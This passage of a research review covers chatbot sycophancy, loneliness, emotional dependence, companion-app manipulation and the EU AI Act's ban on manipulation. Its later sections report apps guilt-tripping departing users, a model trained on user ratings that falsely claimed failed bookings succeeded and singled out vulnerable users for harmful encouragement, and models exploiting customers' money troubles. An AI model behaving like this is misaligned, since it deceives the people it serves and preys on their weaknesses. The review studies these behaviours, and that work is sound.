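In two studies, people did not prefer a chatbot that was more agreeable than the ordinary one. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary chatbot, and rated the objective version lower. They gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot, and also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Yet in separate tests, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary one.

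Together these studies suggest that chatbots already agree with people about as much as people like. A company would gain little by making its chatbot more sycophantic, but might lose users by making it less so. The market looks consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear trend toward more or less sycophancy since 2024.

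Companies may still be able to reduce sycophancy without losing users. Naveed and Fain did not separate disagreement from coldness, so people may have disliked the objective chatbot's manner more than its opinions. Manner is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three chatbots the same instructions on tone and most people still preferred the sycophantic one. But people also value things other than agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a larger margin than they preferred the ordinary chatbot to the extra-sycophantic one. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 also narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings at least as much as GPT-4o did.

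## What repeated use does to mood and human relationships

People who enjoy talking to a chatbot tend to return to it, so an effect too small to notice in one conversation could add up over many, or fade as the novelty wears off. In most experiments people feel better just after a conversation, but trials of several weeks have found little lasting change in loneliness or well-being. People's preferences about whom to confide in do seem to change.

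### The lift after one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that 19.5 per cent of App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 per cent of reviews of ChatGPT. Most of these reviews were positive, but lonely people who found the app disappointing may not have reviewed it.

The paper's experiments are better evidence. In one, people spent 15 minutes either talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers told another group that the chatbot was a person, and analysed only those in it who believed this. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

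| What people did for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 34 | 27 | −7 |
| Talked to a chatbot they took for a person | 43 | 33 | −10 |
| Talked to a stranger | 38 | 31 | −7 |
| Watched YouTube | 32 | 29 | −3 (not significant) |
| Did nothing | 41 | 46 | +5 |

The chatbot did about as well as the stranger, and sitting alone made people lonelier. But the groups had only 32 to 58 people each and started at different levels, so the experiment can't rank the chatbot and the stranger precisely.

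The chatbot's manner strongly affected how much it reduced loneliness. In another experiment, 1,381 people talked to one of three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal, unemotional assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. People rated how heard these chatbots made them feel at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively.

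The researchers also had people talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during the average conversation, but people were nearly as lonely at the start of the next day's session as they had been at the start of the last. Loneliness also declined slowly over the week in both groups, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in. Chatbot users were less lonely than the comparison group right after a conversation, but not clearly so before one. The conversations could apparently give people the same relief every day, but there is little sign that it accumulated.

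All these experiments assigned people to a partner, whereas people normally choose one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice matters. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two thirds chose the AI, which they expected to be much less judgmental. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

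People who chose the AI and got it found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not find the conversation more empathetic or enjoyable. Yet an automated analysis found the AI's replies to both groups equally empathetic, so the difference seems to have come from whether people wanted to talk to an AI. Users' ratings of chatbots may therefore be a poor predictor of how other people would respond to the same replies.

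Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. But their figures suggest that talking to a human changed preferences more. The share who wanted an AI rose only from 68 to 70.1 per cent in the group assigned to the AI, while it fell from 62 to 45.5 per cent in the group assigned to a human. People in the human group also found their partner less judgmental than they had expected, which someone who always picks the chatbot never gets to discover.

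### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known long trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked) and the medium (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

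A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of the assigned topic or medium on any of these outcomes. However, participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Only the first result comes from random assignment, because participants decided for themselves whether to use the chatbot for longer than the minimum.

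The trial had no group without a chatbot. The first version reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end, but people in the week-long experiment became less lonely just by answering daily questions. The 981 participants were also unusually diligent, because the researchers had excluded those among the 2,539 enrolled who missed too many surveys or hardly used the chatbot.

*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a published critique, argues that the trial does not show harm. People who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more. The effects were tiny, and participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, which seems too little to make many people lonely or dependent. The critique adds that the same weaknesses prevent the trial from showing that chatbots are safe.

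One of its statistical arguments is mistaken. It objects that the researchers analysed final scores instead of changes, and gives the hypothetical example of a very lonely man who uses the chatbot heavily, improves a great deal and still ends the month lonelier than most. But the analysis adjusted for starting scores, so it would in effect have compared him with others who started equally lonely, and his improvement would have counted in the chatbot's favour. The adjustment does not account for events during the month, though. Someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other.

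A longer study can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

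Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, but according to PsyPost they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Knowing which came first would not establish the cause. For example, a woman who moves to a new city might start using a chatbot in her first month and feel lonely by her sixth, but she might have felt just as lonely without it.

### Chatbots compared with people

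UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that included the missing comparisons. For two weeks, 296 first-year university students texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students reported less negative mood after using it.

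This is compatible with the week-long experiment, which found a benefit in the minutes after a conversation. This trial measured loneliness before the two weeks and again on day 15, when a brief lift would have worn off.

The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. But students were more likely to express empathy in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter, though the trial did not test this. Texting a fellow student can also lead to a friendship on campus, which a chatbot can't offer. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots might do more for isolated groups such as the elderly.

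*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, compared with a control group. People who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported greater effects on their relationships. The overall result could therefore hide changes in the people most drawn to companions, though this evidence is again correlational.

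### Wanting more and liking less

Emotional dependence is harder to measure than loneliness. Frequent use doesn't establish it, since people can use something often without depending on it emotionally, as with a dictionary. Asking people whether they are dependent only works if they have noticed it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a distinction from addiction research in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They distinguished liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting may increase while liking decreases.

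Participants rated how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot after each conversation. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. The researchers also asked about reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. Such reliance is not always unhealthy, because the advice may be good. None of these questions directly measures whether the chatbot is displacing other support.

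Kirk and colleagues identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that accompanied relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or taking a personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting measured amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They assigned some participants to discuss emotional topics and others to discuss politics.

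On a 100-point scale, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as ratings of the friendly versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Separation distress rose in every group. It rose fastest with the friendly versions, where it averaged 6 points higher. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas they usually expect a good friend to understand them better over time.

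Attachment peaked at a friendliness of about +0.5, and people found the most effusive version off-putting. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 scored +0.28 and that models had become friendlier since 2023.

About 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Both trends are noisy, so some people will fall into this group by chance, and the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the friendly version also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. The pattern is an early sign of dependence, which is far from a clinical disorder.

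The chatbot's friendliness had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The AI Security Institute's advice trial likewise found no lasting gain in well-being.

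People saw the friendly versions as more like a friend, by 14 points on a scale from tool to friend, though most still leaned towards "tool". Using these versions also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious.

### Whom people would rather ask

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's view of their friends and family, in five studies with 3,075 people in total. In the first, 228 people said what they wanted when they needed advice. They wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI, but wanted information about equally from both.

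A second group of 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored no higher for information, but it scored higher for emotional support (an effect size of 0.54) and validation (0.73), which people had said were the main things they wanted from other people.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally consult about a problem, then discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26. If Ruth felt this way after discussing her sister with a chatbot, she might not phone the friend who knows them both.

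The main study is the three-week one described earlier, which assigned 1,364 Americans to have 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. On a 7-point scale, their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's.

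People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating their real-world interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Yet they spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think they had begun to judge those interactions against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. Talking to a friend who needs the whole story explained may seem less satisfying when a chatbot appears to understand it at once.

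These differences are small, and 5.51 is still a high score. The researchers tracked satisfaction during the three weeks, but people without a chatbot answered only the opening and closing surveys, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers also chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery should matter most. However, the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. Most participants in the fifth study, described earlier, still preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

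Many developers now let chatbots remember their users, which might deepen users' attachment. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user.

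Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, but these feelings grew at about the same rate with all three versions. Repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving a chatbot access to past conversations had little effect on attachment or well-being. In the Google DeepMind study, however, users' disclosures of personal information increased faster with the version that remembered them.

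After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Users of the version with memory and the version with no personal information had become less comfortable asking humans, but users of the version with a questionnaire profile had not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine and so competes less with people, but this is a guess. The study also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot, so it can't show how much of the decline the conversations caused.

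The four-week ChatGPT trial gives stronger evidence that personal conversations change preferences, because it assigned topics at random. At the beginning and end, Fang's team asked the same 981 people whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. People could choose both. Shi and colleagues analysed the answers.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
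|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use alone doesn't explain this change, since people who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed their minds. But the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much the same participants socialised. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no change in social time, which suggests that preferences can shift within a month without a measurable loss of human contact. People may see their friends as often as before but tell them less. Most of these studies would miss this, because they recorded how much people socialised or whom they said they would consult, not whom they actually confided in.

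### When a companion changes or disappears

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost daily access to the chatbot when it ended, and most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, just before that loss. The researchers then let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44 per cent did, and they reported more separation distress than those who did not (66 points compared with 36).

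Some of those goodbyes were probably just politeness, but people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as people in a separate study were after a single conversation. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

These participants had known their chatbot for four weeks and knew when the study would end, whereas people who lose a companion chatbot may have talked to it for years and get little warning. In the interviews mentioned earlier, users of a closed companion described something like bereavement. The interviews show that such grief can be serious, but the people who miss a companion most may also be the most willing to be interviewed. Some former users of Ash, the withdrawn wellbeing chatbot, switched to a general-purpose one, so they may have missed a replaceable service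 more than a particular companion.

An update can change how a companion chatbot responds. Kirk and colleagues describe the reports of distress after outages and such changes as circumstantial, so it is unclear how many users are affected. The possibility of distress still creates a difficulty for developers, because making a chatbot less affectionate might keep new users from becoming attached, but existing users could feel rejected.

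## When emotional influence becomes manipulation

A chatbot that cheers its users up or keeps them coming back isn't necessarily manipulating them, just as friends who comfort, flatter or guilt one another aren't always being manipulative. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where influence becomes manipulation. Among the clearer cases, the best documented involve companion apps that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

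### Three definitions

Most definitions start by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person honest reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Other writers often separate the covert influence from the exploitation of weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises covert influence, and describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without her full awareness or understanding. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, emphasise the exploitation of weaknesses, and describe manipulation as bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias.

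The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt. On his view, influence is manipulative when the aim of showing someone good reasons doesn't explain it. He used to call such influence careless, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifferent", because a manipulator may plan with great care. The manipulator is indifferent only to whether the other person sees good reasons for what she does.

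Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister and tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she is going to bed. The table applies each definition to three replies the chatbot might send.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Exploits a weakness | Indifferent to her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting: "That sounds painful. Get some sleep." | No | No | Depends on why the chatbot gives such replies |
| Flattering: "You understand people far better than your sister does." | Yes, if Ruth takes it for an honest opinion | Yes, her wish to be in the right | Yes |
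| Guilt-inducing: "Going already? I'll be all alone." | No, the pressure is obvious | Yes, her reluctance to hurt anyone | Yes |

The flattery counts as manipulation under all three definitions, provided Ruth doesn't see through it. The guilt-inducing reply counts under only some of them, because Ruth can tell that the chatbot is pressing her to stay. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could still call this reply manipulative on the grounds that its purpose is hidden, since Ruth may not realise that longer conversations earn the company money. But the company may profit from comforting her too, so the same reasoning could make the comforting reply manipulative as well.

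Klenk's definition has a similar difficulty. Under this definition, the comforting reply isn't manipulative if developers trained the chatbot to say such things because rest helps people think, but the same reply is manipulative if they trained it that way only because comforted users come back, even though the advice is good. Many people would find that too harsh, because a friend's hug doesn't reveal any reasons either and they wouldn't call it manipulative.

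The second definition gives the most plausible results for these three replies, but it needs to specify what counts as a weakness. Wanting comfort after a quarrel is not a defect in Ruth's judgment, but a company could take advantage of it.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate. Taken literally, this would mean that a chatbot without intentions could never manipulate anyone. Their experiments don't depend on whether chatbots have intentions, because the researchers count manipulative cues in a model's replies and measure what people do afterwards.

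Even between people, it is unclear how far manipulation has to be intentional. *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses whether a manipulator must aim to put someone in a faulty state of mind or only in a particular state of mind, and whether a person can have such an aim without being conscious of it. For example, a man who sulks until his family gives in may never have admitted to himself that this is his aim.

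*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes considering whether influence is accidental, and suggests that generative AI may influence people in ways that are neither intended nor accidental. If a chatbot's phrasing happens to remind a user of her late mother and she stays up talking to it, the influence is accidental. But if the chatbot pleads with her because earlier pleas kept people talking and training made them more common, it pleads because of the effect pleading has on people. That seems close enough to an aim to call it manipulation, even if nobody planned it.

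Researchers who study deceptive design already define it without reference to intent. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps for "dark patterns", which they define as interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent". They found substantial dark patterns in all five, including misleading claims. Intent still matters for blame. A company that instructs its chatbot to plead with users is more culpable than one that hasn't noticed its chatbot doing so, at least until the second company is told.

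### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave a chatbot. They first measured how often users say goodbye, and found a farewell in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations in each of three sets. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A farewell is a clear signal to the app that an engaged user is about to leave.

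The researchers then tested six apps, with 200 farewells each. They had GPT-4o, rather than real users, write four messages to each companion, then sent a standard goodbye. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the reply was manipulative.

When users said goodbye to the five commercial companion apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

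The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, accounted for about a third of the manipulative replies. Friends say this out of politeness, so some readers may think this definition of manipulation is too broad. Excluding this tactic would lower the overall rate to about 25 per cent, or slightly more because some replies used two tactics.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The researchers didn't test the sixth tactic, a rare one in which the companion ignored the goodbye.

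| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Claims to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
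| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

The study's best-known figure, a rise in activity of up to 14-fold, comes from the second row, where Jessie told users it had one more thing to say before they went. The rise is large partly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever replied. The hint kept people for about 98 seconds instead of 16, and they had to write back to learn what Jessie had to say. A person who said the same thing to someone who was leaving would probably get an answer too.

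Enjoyment explained none of the extra activity after a manipulative reply. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent of users answered politely and 15 per cent negatively. When Jessie claimed to grab the user's arm, a third of users reacted negatively, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages but not why they stayed longer, so angry users may have sent a quick retort and then left.

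Guilt didn't explain any of it either, but people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes users who describe "guilt and shame" about abandoning one, and cites reports of companions saying that being left hurts or frightens them. The experiment may therefore underestimate the effect of guilt on people who are already attached. Another experiment found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but both are short.

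The hint is also the tactic companies have the least reason to give up. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did not make them any more inclined to stop using the app. Companies may drop cruder tactics because those drive customers away.

Some pressure to continue is harder to classify. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions ended every turn with another question. One companion told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear all about his day that night. A parent might say the same thing, but the remark could also be a way to keep him using the app.

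### How training on approval can produce it

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the apps' developers had asked for these replies. The developers may have instructed the companions to be clingy, or the companions may have imitated clingy lovers in fiction. Training on users' approval may also have produced the behaviour without anyone requesting it.

Such training makes a reply more common if people reward it, whatever their reasons. It can also teach a chatbot to treat people differently. Suppose that 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-down when a chatbot encourages a bad habit and a thumbs-up when it gives honest advice, while the other 2 do the opposite. If each thumbs-up counts as +1 and each thumbs-down as −1, honest advice to everyone scores 96 and encouragement to everyone scores −96. Honest advice to the 98 and encouragement to the other 2 scores 100. The chatbot is therefore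 rewarded most for finding the two vulnerable users and misleading only them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model on user feedback can teach it to manipulate users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use, even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded this. It identified those users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

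The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so ordinary testing could easily miss such behaviour. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The main limitation is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment shows what training does if some users behave this way, but not how many real users do.

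A milder version of the problem reached the public in spring 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that, in the company's words, aimed to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This new reward, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

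OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their reactions more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called "the wrong call". User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model's responses were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible.

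People who confide in chatbots may be especially exposed to sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models agree with users more when a message includes emotional context. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs. For example, a woman upset with her sister may need someone to acknowledge that she is hurt, but the chatbot may also agree that her sister meant to hurt her.

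### Manipulation on instruction

Newer tests examine what happens when a business gives a chatbot a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants. They asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, then instructed it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

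Fourteen of the models promoted the business's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The researchers also compared customers who said they were anxious with otherwise identical customers who said they were calm. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased how often the models used the customer's state as leverage by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It promoted the business's choice in at most about 2 per cent of replies, so other developers could presumably prevent this too.

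Jiang and colleagues used scripted customers, so their test shows what models will say but not whether it influences real people. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested both with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told it either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. The other participants read cards that argued for one side.

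In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only its goal, without that instruction. Yet the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged an opposing group. These are correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, but they fit earlier evidence that chatbots persuade more by seeming informative than by stirring emotion. The study did not test companionship, where a chatbot has more to make people feel guilty about.

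People don't always notice when a chatbot has a hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Noticing manipulation may not protect people from it either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who had identified a manipulative design still said it influenced them.

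### Whether simulated empathy is deceptive

Some critics think a chatbot misleads people simply by sounding as if it cares. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, call this "affective misinformation". They argue that when a chatbot says "I'm here for you", it implies that someone is present and concerned, although the system neither understands nor feels anything. The sentence may contain no factual error, but it can still lead a lonely person to trust and depend on something that cannot care about them.

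Bhat and Long examined six chatbots and found several features that encourage this impression, including warm language, remembered details and replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing. The last example is weaker than they suggest. Language models generate text piece by piece, so the gradual display partly reflects how the system works, although Bhat and Long say the full reply is usually ready almost at once.

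One objection is that users know they are talking to a machine. Deception requires a false belief, and the users who call a chatbot "just a tool" don't hold one. People also cry at films without believing that the characters exist. Bhat and Long accept that many users know this, but argue that the feeling persists anyway. They cite schoolchildren who described ChatGPT as understanding while acknowledging that it was artificial.

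Simulated empathy can influence people even when they aren't deceived. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), for example, people who could describe how chatbots flatter them still felt the attraction. If a company takes advantage of that attraction, the objection is to exploitation rather than deception, and reminding users that the chatbot is a machine doesn't address it.

The charge of deception is stronger when a chatbot makes claims about itself. "That sounds painful" can be a fair description of what Ruth has written, even if a machine produces it. But when the chatbot says "I'll be all alone", it claims a need that we have no good reason to think it has, and Ruth may act on that claim. People may also believe such claims even when they know they are talking to a machine. Children often attribute feelings to machines that they know to be machines, and in the month-long British trial,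 friendlier chatbots made adults somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

### The European ban and the missing baseline

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a practice is banned only if it meets all of these conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must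 be reasonably likely to follow.

The Act combines parts of all the philosophical definitions. Subliminal techniques are hidden, and impairing someone's decisions resembles exploiting their weaknesses. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines do not require any human to have intended the deception, despite the word "purposefully", as long as the system uses the techniques. A company could therefore break the law by training a system that manipulates people, even if it never meant to do so. The Act also requires an effect on a decision and likely harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues regard even a failed attempt to manipulate as harmful.

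The farewell experiment nearly meets the condition about decisions. Participants were randomly assigned a manipulative or neutral reply, so the neutral group shows what people would otherwise have done, which was to leave. The experiment falls short on the condition about harm, because another minute and a half with a chatbot harms hardly anyone. A stronger case would need evidence about people who lose sleep or money night after night.

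For serious personal decisions, the opposite is true. If Ruth stops speaking to her sister after months of flattering replies, the harm may be significant, but it is hard to know what she would have done otherwise. The Act doesn't specify whether to compare the flattering chatbot with no chatbot, a friend or a more neutral chatbot, and the choice of comparison could change the verdict, as in Tappin's argument about emotional support.

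The baselines in the 2026 tests are of limited use here. Jiang and colleagues recorded what a model recommends when it has no hidden goal. This comparison shows that an instruction changed the model's advice, but not whether the advice changed anyone's decision. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to a model with people who read one-sided cards. In the health experiment, the cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed less effective there.

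Even a well-chosen comparison group gives only an average effect. Suppose 30 of 100 people who used a flattering chatbot broke with a relative, compared with 20 of 100 who used a neutral one. The flattery would account for about 10 additional breaks, but no one could tell from the figures whether Ruth's was one of them.

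## Whether therapy by chatbot reduces symptoms

In randomised trials, people who use a therapy chatbot for a few weeks usually end up slightly less depressed than people who don't. The evidence on anxiety is mixed. Most of these trials tested older chatbots that choose from prewritten replies. Few followed anyone for more than three months, and very few compared a chatbot with a human therapist.

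### The Therabot trial

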